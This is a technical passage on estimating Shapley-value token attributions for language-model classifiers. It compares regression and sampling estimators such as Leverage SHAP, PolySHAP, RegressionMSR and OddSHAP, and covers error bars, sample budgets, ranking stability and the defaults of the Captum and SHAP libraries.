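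Regression's advantage would grow with the length of the text if σᵢ² stayed the same, because n−1 grows much faster than the harmonic sum. But as texts get longer, a typical word's contribution and its variance both shrink. In the earlier example, where the output jumps from 0 to 1 once more than half of 200 words are present, permutation sampling needed 158,406 evaluations for a standard error of half of each word's Shapley value. The simple formula for regression does not apply to this game, because the misfit depends strongly on the size of the coalition. The full calculation gives about 61,500 evaluations for Leverage SHAP and 157,000 for KernelSHAP. None of these three figures uses pairing. KernelSHAP therefore has almost no advantage over permutation sampling here, while Leverage SHAP is about 2.6 times as efficient, a ratio that stays nearly the same for longer texts.

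## Replacing the straight line with a richer model

KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP predict the model's output by adding up one number per token, and their error depends on how far those predictions miss. Because a more flexible function can fit the output more closely, several recent estimators evaluate v on a sample of coalitions, fit such a function f to the results, and compute the Shapley values of f. The exact Shapley values of f must be quick to compute, as they are for polynomials and decision trees. The language model runs only on the sampled coalitions.

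### What a straight line misses in "not very good"

"Good" raises the score by 3 on its own but lowers it by 1 when "not" is already there. A single number for "good" cannot express both effects. Adding terms for pairs of words solves this:

$$v(S)=-[\text{not}]+3\,[\text{good}]-4\,[\text{not, good}]+[\text{very, good}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if S contains all the words in it and 0 otherwise. Dividing each term equally among its words gives the exact Shapley values.

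Paired KernelSHAP already computes these values without the pair terms, so a richer model can improve on it only when three or more tokens interact. All three tokens interact in the altered example, where the full phrase scores 2 and the Shapley values of "not", "very" and "good" are −2, 1.5 and 2.5.

Suppose we evaluate all eight coalitions of the altered example and fit the pair terms by ordinary least squares, with equal weight on every coalition. The fitted model has no term for the three words together, so each prediction is off by 0.375. Its Shapley values are −2.25, 1.25 and 2.25, each 0.25 too low. More evaluations cannot help, because we have already evaluated every coalition. Fumagalli and colleagues call this misspecification bias. Decision trees with at most two splits on any path have the same problem, because a sum of such trees contains only single-word and pair effects.

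### Fitting trees and sampling their errors

RegressionMSR, the estimator of Witter and colleagues, removes this bias by estimating the Shapley values of the prediction errors. Shapley values are linear, so

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f)$$

The first part comes directly from the fitted model. For the second, write the Shapley value as φᵢ(v) = Σ cᵢ(S)v(S), where cᵢ(S) is the coefficient of v(S) once the terms of the Shapley formula are collected, positive if S contains i and negative if it does not. If the program draws coalition S with probability q(S), the estimate is

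$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(f)+\frac1m\sum_{\text{sampled }S}\frac{c_i(S)}{q(S)}\,\bigl[v(S)-f(S)\bigr]$$

The expected value of one term in the sum is its value for each coalition S, multiplied by q(S) and added over all coalitions. The probabilities cancel, which leaves Σ cᵢ(S)[v(S) − f(S)], or φᵢ(v − f). Adding φᵢ(f) gives φᵢ(v), however poorly f fits. In the example, the pair model's errors have a Shapley value of 0.25 for each word, which is the amount missing from the pair model's own Shapley values.

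This argument assumes that f does not depend on the coalitions used for the correction. If trees reproduced all their training outputs perfectly, the errors on those coalitions would be zero, and so would the correction. The estimate would then keep all the bias of f. Cross-fitting avoids this:

1. Draw m coalitions, evaluate v on them and divide them into k groups.
2. For each group, fit a model to the other k−1 groups.
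3. Compute that model's Shapley values and correct them using only the group left out.
4. Average the k results.

Every evaluation then serves for both fitting and correction, but never for the same model.

By the same formula, the variance for a fixed f is at most 1/m times the mean square of cᵢ(S)[v(S) − f(S)]/q(S), so halving every prediction error divides this bound by four. Witter and colleagues draw the size s of S with probability proportional to 1/√(s(n−s)). With this choice, the squared error that the trees minimise in training is, on average, proportional to the variance bound.

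For a 50-token text with 2,000 evaluations and outputs typically about 2 in size, the bound allows a typical error of 0.12 per token without a fitted model. If trees predict the outputs to within about 0.1, the allowed error falls to about 0.006.

Fitting a weighted straight line without cross-fitting makes the correction zero for every sample, so RegressionMSR is identical to Leverage SHAP. With cross-fitting, the straight-line version becomes unbiased, but its error was 17% higher on average over eight tabular data sets. Cross-fitting helps trees more. Witter and colleagues compared trees with and without cross-fitting on 112 combinations of data set and weighting of coalition sizes, most of which define quantities other than the Shapley value. The cross-fitted trees were more accurate in 90 of them. The trees without cross-fitting typically had 1.8 times the error, though they ran 2.6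 to 9.9 times faster.

With 40n evaluations, cross-fitted trees had a lower error than Leverage SHAP on seven of the eight data sets, and 3.4 times lower on average. The models explained for the larger data sets were random forests, which favours an estimator that fits trees. But the smaller data sets used neural networks, and the trees still reduced the error by a factor of about 3 on two of those and 31 on another. Further tests suggest tree-based RegressionMSR is also particularly resistant to noise in the evaluations, which matters when a language model's output is sampled at random.

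### Adding interaction terms to the regression

Another way to avoid the bias is to keep KernelSHAP's weights. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, add terms for groups of players to its regression and minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n}w(|S|)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{T\subseteq S}\beta_T\Bigr]^2$$

Here T runs over a chosen list of groups, which must include every single token. The coefficients must add up to v(N) − v(∅). The Shapley values follow by dividing each coefficient equally within its group:

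$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|}$$

In the altered example, the list might contain the three words and the three pairs. Fitting the model to all coalitions gives coefficients of −1.5 for "not", −0.5 for "very" and 2.5 for "good". The pair coefficients are 1.5 for "not very", −2.5 for "not good" and 2.5 for "very good". "Not" therefore receives −1.5 + (1.5 − 2.5)/2 = −2, its exact Shapley value. The model has no three-word term, and its predictions for the six intermediate coalitions are all off by 0.5, but these errors cancel in the Shapley values.

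The Shapley values are the coefficients of the best-fitting straight line under these weights. A least-squares fit is a projection, so projecting v onto the polynomials and then onto the straight lines among them gives the same line as projecting v directly. The polynomial therefore has the same Shapley values as v, whichever groups are on the list. A bad choice of groups can increase the error for a given sample, but it causes no bias once the sample covers every coalition.

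The amount of computation depends on p, the number of terms in the regression. Solving the regression takes about mp² operations, and the number of evaluations the accuracy guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to p. A 50-token text has 50 single tokens, 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. With paired sampling, only terms for triples or larger groups can improve the estimates.

Determining the coefficients of all the triples takes at least 39,300 paired evaluations, or about 11 minutes at 17 milliseconds each. Solving the regression then takes about 17 trillion operations, or nearly 3 minutes on a processor that performs 100 billion per second. PolySHAP can instead include only some of the triples.

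On 14-token film-review excerpts scored by DistilBERT, Fumagalli and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.00010 for paired linear regression. Including half of the triples reduced the error to 0.000053, but including all of them reduced it only to 0.000075. For a model of house prices, including all the triples reduced the error about 1,900-fold, from 0.000052 to 0.000000027. Groups of up to three features evidently explain almost all of the house-price model's behavior. DistilBERT also has larger interactions, and each extra coefficient in the regression requires more data to estimate.

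Adding only some of the triples can also worsen the ranking of minor tokens. In games with 60 or more players, the simpler estimators clearly beat PolySHAP on rank correlation, although PolySHAP identified the top five players well. The PolySHAP paper attributes its lower rank correlation to players with small Shapley values, which make up most of a long text.

### Searching for a few important interactions

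Perhaps only a handful of the 19,600 triples matter. SPEX, FourierSHAP and ProxySPEX, all from 2025, assume that a small number of interactions explains most of the output, and try to find them. They write v as a weighted sum of the functions, with values 1 and −1, that separated its odd and even parts. If b_T is the weight for a group of tokens T, known as a Fourier coefficient, then

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\text{ odd}}\frac{b_T}{|T|}$$

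In the altered example, the coefficients are 1.125 for "not", −0.625 for "very", −1.125 for "good" and −0.375 for all three together. The Shapley value of "not" is −2(1.125 − 0.375/3) = −2. If the search misses the three-word term, the estimate is −2.25, a bias of −0.25, the same as before.

ProxySPEX finds its terms by fitting boosted trees to the sampled outputs, converting the trees into Fourier coefficients and keeping the largest. It then computes the Shapley values from those coefficients, without correcting the remaining error.

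Results on text inputs are discouraging if the goal is accurate Shapley values. When Fumagalli and colleagues ran FourierSHAP on the 14-token reviews with 1,440 evaluations, its mean squared error was 0.019, about 30 times that of permutation sampling and 250 times that of Leverage SHAP. Boosted trees without a correction, which are equivalent to ProxySPEX with all its terms kept, had an error of 0.00036.

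The likely reason is that DistilBERT does not fit the assumption. When the researchers analysed it using SPEX with 100,000 samples, its output was spread over many interactions, including the large ones mentioned earlier.

Another method in their benchmark, FFD-RD, shows how much such an assumption can help or hurt. It evaluates a fixed set of coalitions and treats all interactions among five or more players as zero. Its error was less than a sixth of the next best method's for a tree model that diagnoses cancer, but about 2.6 times permutation sampling's on the film reviews.

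ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP with up to 5n evaluations, or 250 for a 50-token text. Witter and colleagues describe KernelSHAP as more accurate above that number, while the PolySHAP paper calls the two comparable.

### OddSHAP: choosing terms with trees, then refitting them

OddSHAP combines this search with PolySHAP's weighted regression, so a missed interaction need not leave a lasting bias. It works as follows:

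1. Draw coalition sizes uniformly, and evaluate each coalition together with its complement.
2. Fit boosted trees to the outputs, and use ProxySPEX to list the interactions with the largest coefficients among groups of 3, 5, 7 or any other odd number of tokens.
3. Keep enough of them to give the regression one term for every ten evaluations, counting the n single tokens.
4. Fit these terms to half the difference between v(S) and v(N∖S) for each pair, using KernelSHAP's weights and constraint.
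5. Compute the Shapley values from the fitted coefficients.

Groups with an even number of tokens are unnecessary because the Shapley value depends only on the odd part of v. OddSHAP uses the trees only to find candidate terms, then re-estimates their coefficients by regression. If m is below 10n, there are too few evaluations for the regression, so OddSHAP returns the Shapley values of the trees.

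In the earlier 50-word example, the model's output depends only on whether a three-word phrase is complete. With 1,000 paired evaluations, OddSHAP could include 50 interactions. If the correct triple is one of them, the regression fits the odd part exactly and recovers all 50 Shapley values without error. The trees have a good chance of finding the triple, because about 240 of the 1,000 coalitions contain the whole phrase.

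When Fumagalli and colleagues varied the settings, allowing one term for every two evaluations led to overfitting. Trees less than five levels deep made the estimates worse, and trees deeper than the default of ten levels improved them little. Without paired sampling, keeping only odd-sized groups performed worst of all, because the even part no longer cancels.

### Where the richer models win and lose

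The table gives each method's mean squared error divided by that of Leverage SHAP, using results from the benchmark by Fumagalli and colleagues with roughly 100 evaluations per player. A value below 1 means the method had a lower error than Leverage SHAP.

| Game | Players | PolySHAP, all triples | Trees, uncorrected | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, reviews | 14 | 1.04 | 4.7 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
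| House prices | 15 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Image classifier | 16 | 1.09 | 1.3 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Cancer diagnosis | 30 | 1.25 | 13 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| Synthetic, independent | 60 | – | 1.9 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Synthetic, correlated | 60 | – | 12 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| NHANES health survey | 79 | – | 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Crime rates | 101 | – | 7.1 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

On the film reviews, the errors are 0.000031 for RegressionMSR and 0.000046 for OddSHAP. The gap is small compared with the variation across the 30 excerpts, and Fumagalli and colleagues treat the two as equally good. Leverage SHAP would need about two and a half times as many evaluations to match RegressionMSR. In the units of the model's output, the typical error per token falls from about 0.009 with Leverage SHAP to 0.006 with RegressionMSR. This gain is useful but much smaller than the gains on some tabular data.

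Leverage SHAP beats uncorrected trees on seven of the eight games and beats RegressionMSR on two. It does slightly better than PolySHAP with all triples on three of the four games where PolySHAP has a result. With 60 players, PolySHAP would need 36,050 terms, but only 5,521 evaluations are available. OddSHAP is the only method in the table that beats Leverage SHAP on every game, but in six of the eight games the model being explained is a boosted tree, whose interactions another tree model should find easily.

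On the cancer data, RegressionMSR's error is more than nine times Leverage SHAP's in the tests by Fumagalli and colleagues, but less than a third of it in the tests by Witter and colleagues, who used even fewer evaluations per feature. Witter and colleagues explained a random forest and used ten-fold cross-fitting. Fumagalli and colleagues explained boosted trees, used different tree-fitting software and do not say whether they cross-fitted. Any of these differences could affect the error, so the result for one implementation of RegressionMSR may not hold for another.

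### One error formula for regression and sampling

The 2026 analysis by Liu and colleagues helps explain this pattern. With enough evaluations, the error of many estimators depends on the same expression:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)\approx\frac1m\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{c_i(S)}{q(S)}\,\bigl[v(S)-h(S)\bigr]\right)$$

The function h is a prediction of v, which some estimators use without ever stating it:

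| Estimator | Prediction h |
|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | zero for every coalition |
| Stratified SVARM | based on averages over coalitions of one size, with and without the token |
| KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP | the best-fitting straight line |
| PolySHAP | the best-fitting polynomial |
| RegressionMSR | the fitted trees or other chosen model |

So in large samples, it makes little difference whether an estimator solves a regression or averages corrected outputs. The estimator's accuracy depends on how well h predicts v and how often it draws each coalition. Trees can fit patterns that a straight line can't, but with a limited sample they may predict the outputs less well. When they do, RegressionMSR has the larger error, as it did on the correlated synthetic data.

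Liu and colleagues use the formula to design an estimator, EASE. It uses some of the evaluations as a pilot sample to choose how often to draw each coalition size. It then draws new coalitions and fits h to minimise the estimated variance, with cross-fitting to avoid bias. They report that EASE has lower errors than existing estimators with the same number of evaluations, for several ways of weighting coalition sizes.

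Adalina, the method by Li and colleagues, also subtracts a prediction from the outputs, but it restricts the prediction to functions whose Shapley values are all zero, so nothing has to be added back. It updates the prediction as it samples. Its main advantage, low memory use, rarely matters for a single text.

Li and colleagues also prove that pairing reduces the error of the unbiased estimators on which Adalina builds if v(S)·v(N∖S) is positive on average. This condition holds when v is a probability above zero. Ordinary KernelSHAP has no such guarantee, because its regression has already removed much of what pairing would cancel.

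### When the extra fitting pays off

Fitting time is rarely an obstacle with a neural language model. For 50 tokens and 5,000 evaluations, the forward passes take 85 seconds at the BERT speed. OddSHAP's regression, with 500 terms and 2,500 rows, needs about 625 million operations, or less than a hundredth of a second on the processor assumed above. Fitting 100 trees takes on the order of 25 million basic steps, and tenfold cross-fitting takes about ten times as many.

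Measurements support this estimate. In the PolySHAP tests on an image transformer, the model calls took nearly all the running time, and the differences between estimators were negligible. When Fumagalli and colleagues simulated evaluations that take only one millisecond each, OddSHAP still reached the lowest errors for a given total time once the budget was large enough.

The computation for OddSHAP's regression grows quickly because the number of terms rises with the number of evaluations. With m evaluations, the regression takes about m³/200 operations, or m²/200 per evaluation. For BERT-base and a 50-token text, it would take as much arithmetic as the forward passes at about 1.5 million evaluations. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend limiting the number of interactions when there are many evaluations.

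The number of evaluations is a more serious constraint. With few samples, cross-fitted trees do worse than KernelSHAP because they cannot yet predict the outputs well. OddSHAP adds no interactions below 10n evaluations, or 500 for a 50-token text. Up to that point it performs comparably to Leverage SHAP and RegressionMSR, so the extra fitting gains little. Clear improvements appear at around 40n in the tests by Witter and colleagues, and at 100n in the table above.

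In one comparison with 10,000 evaluations, OddSHAP's error was at most a sixth of Leverage SHAP's on every game, including the film reviews, and as little as 1/62 on cancer diagnosis. But for a 14-token review, another 6,384 evaluations would give the exact values. The richer models should be most useful for texts too long for exact computation, but the tests on longer inputs all used tree models.

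## Setting the number of samples and checking the result

Every estimator covered so far, simple or elaborate, can return a full list of token scores from too few evaluations. The evaluations behind that list usually contain enough information to estimate its error, and the error tells us how many more evaluations to run. A workable order is:

1. Decide what the attribution is for. For exact values on a text of up to about 15 tokens, evaluate every coalition. Otherwise choose between values within a stated error, a full ranking, and the five strongest tokens.
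2. Run a pilot, such as 20 orderings or 10n evaluations, with complements.
3. Estimate the standard error of each token's value.
4. Calculate how many samples would bring that error down to the target.
5. Run that many in two halves with different random seeds.
6. Compare the halves using the measure chosen in step 1, then pool them. If possible, compare the result with the other estimator as well.

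### Error bars for permutation sampling

Each ordering gives one contribution per token, so the standard error of token i's estimate is sᵢ/√K, where sᵢ is the standard deviation of its contributions across K orderings. With paired sampling, the formula applies to the average contribution from each ordering and its reverse, and K is the number of pairs. In "not very good", for example, "not" contributes −1 in one ordering of every pair and −5 in the other. Treating 20 such orderings as independent gives a standard error of 0.46, but every pair averages exactly −3, so the true error is zero.

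Two tokens can be compared by taking the difference between their contributions in each ordering and computing the standard error of that difference. In orderings where "not" comes after "good", "good" contributes more and "not" contributes less, so their errors tend to have opposite signs. With 100 unpaired orderings, the difference has a standard error of 0.39. Combining the tokens' separate standard errors as if they were independent would give only 0.28.

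### Error bars for KernelSHAP

A regression gives one set of coefficients for the whole sample, so there are no separate contributions to compare. Mayer and Wüthrich, in *Shapley Values*, derive the covariance of the estimates for large samples. For each sampled coalition, let x be a column of n−1 numbers, $x_j=z_j-z_n$, where $z_j$ is 1 if token j is present and 0 otherwise. Let e be the regression's prediction error for that coalition. Then

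$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\beta)\approx\frac{1}{m-2}\,\hat J^{-1}\hat G\,\hat J^{-1},\qquad \hat J=\text{average of }xx^{\top},\quad \hat G=\text{average of }e^2xx^{\top}$$

The square roots of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries are the standard errors of the estimates for the first n−1 tokens. The last token's estimate is the fixed total minus the others, so its variance is the sum of all the entries in the matrix. For "not very good", 400 unpaired draws give standard errors of about 0.12 for "not", 0.08 for "very" and 0.11 for "good".

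With paired sampling, half the difference between the two errors in each pair replaces e, and the number of pairs replaces m−2. Leverage SHAP also weights the squared errors, so each $xx^{\top}$ is multiplied by its regression weight in Ĵ and by the square of that weight in Ĝ.

Mayer and Wüthrich checked the formula on a four-player game, with 1,000 repetitions at each of five sample sizes. It matched the actual spread closely even with the smallest sample, 256 coalitions. This was an easy test because the game has only 14 intermediate coalitions, and 256 draws cover them many times over. With 50 tokens and 250 paired evaluations, the regression fits 49 coefficients to 124 pairs, so it also fits part of the error that the formula is supposed to measure. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 124/(124−49), which raises the standard errors by 29%. With only 49 pairs, the regression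 fits the odd part perfectly and the formula gives a standard error of zero, however wrong the estimates are.

Covert and Lee suggest estimating the variance without a matrix formula by dividing the sample into groups, fitting KernelSHAP to each, and scaling down the variance between the groups' estimates. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, tried this with 1,000 coalitions in 20 groups and occasionally got highly erroneous variances. They note that groups must be large enough to avoid singular regressions. Their groups of 50 coalitions would be far too small for a 50-token text.

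Bootstrapping worked better for them. It draws a new sample, with replacement, from the coalitions already evaluated, refits the regression, and repeats this a few hundred times. The spread of the results estimates the error without another forward pass. Each coalition has to be drawn together with its complement. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct pairs, so a 50-token text needs well over 78 pairs for the refitted regressions to have unique solutions.

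Goldwasser and Hooker preferred a third method, which calculates the error from repeated random evaluations of each coalition. It suits value functions that fill in absent features at random. If the program always replaces absent tokens with the same placeholder, the repeated evaluations are identical, so this method gives an error of zero.

### From a pilot to a budget

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so the pilot has to grow by the factor

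$$\left(\frac{\text{pilot standard error}}{\text{target standard error}}\right)^2$$

Suppose 20 orderings of a 50-token review, in ten pairs, give a largest standard error of 0.08, and the target is 0.02. Reducing the error by a factor of 4 takes 16 times as many samples, or 320 orderings. This increases the number of evaluations from 982 to 15,682, and the running time at the BERT speed from 17 seconds to about four and a half minutes.

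The factor of 16 is uncertain because the variance was estimated from only ten pairs. If the contributions are roughly normal, the true variance could plausibly be anywhere from half to more than three times the estimate, so the required sample is about 8 to 53 times the size of the pilot. Repeating the calculation after 80 orderings narrows this range considerably.

Covert and Lee set the target relative to the spread of the values. They stop when

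$$\max_i \operatorname{SE}(\hat\phi_i)\;<\;t\,\bigl(\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i\bigr)$$

and suggest t = 0.01. If the scores in the review run from −1.2 to 0.8, the range is 2 and the rule gives the target of 0.02 used above. They also used the rule to forecast the necessary sample size during a run, and compared the forecasts with the true requirement over 250 runs. The forecasts started too high and improved as samples accumulated. This is probably because the rule uses the largest of many noisy standard errors, which tends to be an overestimate.

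The rule works well for finding strong tokens. But if "terrible" scores −4 and everything else is near zero, it allows a standard error of 0.04, which is too large to rank words worth 0.02. The rule also fails when no token matters, because the estimates are then pure noise. For 50 tokens, their range is typically about 4.5 standard errors, so the ratio of standard error to range stays near 0.22 however long the program runs. A maximum number of samples is therefore necessary.

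### Rankings and near-ties

The ranking of tokens can be unstable even when the mean squared error is low. Yang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between mean squared error and ranking stability on Yelp (−0.41). An error that is small in the units of the output can still be large compared with the gaps between tokens' values, which determine the ranking. Suppose 45 minor words have values spread evenly between −0.02 and 0.02, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The mean squared difference between two runs is 0.0008, which appears as 0.00 in a table with two decimals, but the two runs' scores for those words have a correlation of only about 0.25.

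For two particular tokens, the number of orderings needed to tell them apart is roughly

$$K\approx\left(\frac{1.96\,s_d}{\text{gap}}\right)^2$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the difference between their contributions. This adapts a formula by Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, who sample each feature separately and can therefore add the two variances. If $s_d$ is 0.5, a gap of 0.1 takes 96 orderings and a gap of 0.01 takes 9,604, or more than two hours for 50 tokens. Even then, a test at the 5% level detects the gap only about half the time. As the gap approaches zero, the number grows without limit, so nearly tied tokens never settle into an order. It makes more sense to report them as tied.

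Someone who wants only the five strongest tokens can ignore most ties, once they have decided whether "strongest" means the highest scores or the largest absolute values. The relevant gap is then the one between fifth and sixth place. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives a guarantee for the top K in terms of this gap. If every estimate is within half the gap of its true value, no other token can rank above one of the true top five. For a gap of 0.1 in probability, errors must be below 0.05, and the Hoeffding bound calculated earlier for that error across all 50 tokens together was 6,081 orderings. Based on the estimated variances, far fewer will usually be enough.

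Goldwasser and Hooker also provide two tests that use these variances. One test verifies the top five as a set by comparing each member with every token outside the set. The other verifies their order by checking first place against all the rest, then second place, and stopping at the first comparison it cannot confirm. They ran both tests 50 times on each of 30 inputs from five tabular data sets, with KernelSHAP and with separately sampled features. The error rates stayed within the chosen limits in every case.

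The tests often confirmed few ranks. On a credit data set with 20 features, they confirmed one rank at the 5% level in the typical explanation, and for more than a quarter of the inputs they could not confirm even the top feature. In a ranked list of 50 tokens, chance probably partly determines many more positions.

Running such a test repeatedly and stopping as soon as it passes makes false positives more common. If two tokens are tied and we test them at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, we will find a "significant" difference about 19% of the time. One solution is to fix the number of samples after the pilot and test once, on new samples. Goldwasser and Hooker also adapt a sequential test that permits checking at any time but requires stronger evidence. With KernelSHAP and a 10% error limit, this test failed to confirm the order of the top five on at least one test input in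 every one of the five data sets. It did confirm the top five as a set, so testing the set is better when the order is unimportant.

### Comparing runs and estimators

Comparing the two halves of the final run tests the error bars. Each token's score is the difference between its estimates from the two halves, divided by the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If the error bars are right, only two or three of 50 tokens should score beyond ±2. If ten do, the standard errors are too small.

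A ranking can be checked by its rank stability between the two halves of a run. A stability of 0.7 implies about 0.82 between two full-length runs, since pooling the halves cuts the noise variance in half. Yang and colleagues treat a stability of 0.40 as acceptable, which is lenient because such a ranking would have a correlation of only about 0.63 with the exact one. The top five can be checked by counting the tokens the halves share. Two random lists of five from a 50-token text share half a token on average.

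Agreement between permutation sampling and KernelSHAP is stronger evidence that the estimates are correct than agreement between two runs of either one. Agreement between seeds shows that random error is small, but it doesn't rule out an error that every run repeats, such as a penalty that sets the same weak tokens to zero each time or a program that always stops its orderings early. Permutation sampling with complete orderings has neither problem, and it doesn't need a matrix inverse. If its estimates match KernelSHAP's to within the combined standard errors, both errors are unlikely, as are most programming mistakes in either estimator.

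The two estimators must draw their coalitions separately, because they always give the same estimates from the coalitions of a single ordering and its reverse. Both also use the same value function, so a badly chosen way of removing tokens will distort both estimates equally.

A correct sum is not evidence that the scores are accurate, because both estimators force the scores to add up to v(all) − v(none). They would still do so if we replaced every intermediate output with a random number. A wrong sum indicates a programming error, a penalty applied without the constraint, or a model that returned different outputs for the same coalition.

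### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores or ranks change with the seed | Too few samples, or near-ties | Compare the changes with the standard errors, then sample more or report ties |
| Large scores of opposite sign that nearly cancel | A near-singular regression | Check the matrix and add coalitions |
| Many regression scores of exactly zero | An L1 penalty | Refit the stored outputs without the penalty |
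| The same input gives different outputs | Randomly sampled generations | Measure the noise, or score a fixed answer |
| Standard errors of zero | A regression with no spare equations, or a rare effect missing from the pilot | Add samples and recalculate |

The second failure can occur even when the sampled matrix has full rank. Suppose "strong" and "coffee" are both worth 0.1, and only one sampled coalition separates them, by including "strong" without "coffee". The other coalitions determine only their sum, 0.2, so this one determines how to divide it. If an unrelated interaction makes the output there 2 higher than the additive prediction, "strong" gets 2.1 and "coffee" gets −1.9. With hundreds of random coalitions, no two of 50 tokens will be both present or both absent in all but one. But when the sample is barely large enough, some combination of many tokens is usually almost as poorly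 determined.

A simple check for Leverage SHAP is to compute the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the weighted sample's regression matrix, with the constraint removed. Musco and Witter prove that these eigenvalues are equal over all coalitions, so the ratio in the sample should not be too far above 1. For 50 tokens, random-matrix theory suggests a ratio of roughly 4 with 500 pairs, 20 with 124 and more than 1,000 with 55.

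A token that scores exactly zero under both estimators probably has no effect. If only the regression gives zero, the penalty is the more likely explanation, and refitting without the penalty requires no new model evaluations.

### When the same coalition gives different outputs

If a language model writes a new answer for each coalition, part of the error comes from the random choice of words. Evaluating about 20 coalitions five times each gives a rough estimate of this noise. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) divides the variance into two parts, one from generating different texts and one from scoring the same text differently, which happens when another language model does the scoring. If most of the variance comes from scoring, it helps to score each answer several times, which usually takes less computation than generating more answers.

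A fixed budget can go towards repeating coalitions or towards drawing new ones. Let τ² be the noise variance of one evaluation, and suppose the program evaluates each coalition R times in each of K orderings. A marginal contribution is the difference between two averages, so the variance of the estimate is about

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(\sigma_i^2+\frac{2\tau^2}{R}\right)=\frac{R\,\sigma_i^2+2\tau^2}{KR}$$

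The budget fixes KR, so the variance is lowest at R = 1. With 400 evaluations per position and σᵢ = τ = 0.3, one evaluation per coalition gives a standard error of 0.026, and ten give 0.052. *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects* (2018) proves the same rule, for unbiased and independent noise, in the related problem of dividing the variance of a model's output among its inputs. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) also recommends using as many orderings as possible. The rule holds for regression too, because repeats reduce only the noise, while new coalitions also reduce the error from the misfit.

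The empty and full inputs are exceptions, since every ordering uses them. Covert and Lee first estimate the average output for these two inputs, then draw a new coalition and new noise for each further sample. With τ = 0.3, evaluating each input once leaves a standard error of 0.42 in the total, and evaluating each 20 times reduces it to about 0.09. With 50 tokens, an error in the total shifts each score by only about a fiftieth of that error.

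Naudot and colleagues reuse stored answers, which means they also reuse the noise in those answers. To estimate the Shapley values of the average output, the same answer can be used for both neighbouring tokens within an ordering, but a new one should be generated if the coalition comes up again in a later ordering. Once all of a short text's coalitions have been evaluated, generating new answers for them is also the only way left to improve the estimate.

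Repeating can also pay off when a second answer takes much less computation than the first. If processing the prompt takes c times as much computation as generating one answer, and the program can reuse the processed prompt, the best number of answers per coalition is about

$$R=\sqrt{\frac{2\tau^2c}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

For a long document with c = 8 and τ = σᵢ, that comes to four answers. In a regression, the mean squared misfit replaces σᵢ², and there is no factor of 2.

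High noise also makes the choice of estimator matter less. In the noise test by Musco and Witter, with 10n evaluations, Leverage SHAP remained more accurate than the SHAP library's KernelSHAP up to a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and the two were close at 0.5 and above. More evaluations reduce the error, and where the model's probabilities are available, scoring a fixed answer by its log-probability removes the sampling noise.

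## Choosing an estimator for a given job

Many people call a library function and accept its default estimator and budget, which suit some text lengths much better than others.

### What the libraries do by default

Captum offers both kinds of estimator. By default, its *Shapley Value Sampling* averages over 25 random orderings, and its *KernelShap* draws 25 coalitions. The older interface of SHAP's permutation explainer runs ten orderings and their reverses, with 2(n+1) evaluations for each pair.

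In SHAP releases up to 2025, the kernel explainer drew 2n + 2,048 coalitions by default. For text, those releases defaulted to the partition explainer, which estimates Owen values, with 500 evaluations. Defaults change between versions, so specifying the method and the budget in the code is safer.

| Default | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | Too small when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, 25 orderings | 1,227 | 12,477 | more than 25 words may share the credit equally |
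| Captum, 25 coalitions | 27 | 27 | there are more than 26 players |
| SHAP, 10 orderings with reverses | 1,020 | 10,020 | more than 20 words may share the credit equally |
| SHAP, kernel | 2,148 | 3,048 | there are more than 256 players |
| SHAP, partition | 500 | 500 | there are more than about 27 tokens |

The limits differ in severity. Captum's default of 25 coalitions cannot determine the regression's coefficients when there are more than 26 players, so it is unusable for most texts. SHAP's kernel explainer falls below 10 evaluations per player at 257 players, which makes its errors larger, but it usually still produces a solution. The partition explainer cannot separate all the tokens when there are more than about 27.

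Sampling a fixed number of orderings has no such cut-off, because the number of model evaluations grows with the length of the text. The limit in the table applies to classifiers whose output jumps once enough evidence is present, because only one word in each ordering then gets credit.

By default, Captum also treats every number in the input as a separate player. If the input is BERT's embeddings, with 768 numbers per token, a 50-token text has 38,400 players, and 25 orderings take about 960,000 evaluations. A feature mask fixes this by grouping each token's numbers into one player. The same mask can group all the padding into a single player.

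Captum also replaces absent features with zero by default. For a model that reads token IDs, zero is the first token in the vocabulary. That is the padding token in BERT but an exclamation mark in GPT-2, so a nearly empty coalition in GPT-2 would be almost all exclamation marks.

Speed also depends on the settings. Captum evaluates one coalition at a time unless the user raises the number per call. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) used the default 25 orderings to explain classifiers that compare two sentences. Those runs took a few days, which they attribute to the lack of batching, while gradient-based methods took at most an hour.

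For permutation sampling, SHAP has two advantages over Captum. It pairs each ordering with its reverse, which improves the estimates, while Captum draws its orderings independently. SHAP can also skip an evaluation when a feature's replacement equals its current value, so padding at the end of a text need not require any model runs. For value functions that average over many replacement texts, SHAP's documentation recommends its sampling explainer over its kernel explainer.

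Captum's function for exact Shapley values goes through all n! orderings of n features and takes n · n! model evaluations. For seven features, that is 35,280 evaluations, although only 128 coalitions exist. Captum's documentation advises using the function for fewer than seven features. Evaluating each coalition once and applying the Shapley formula directly is feasible for about twice as many features.

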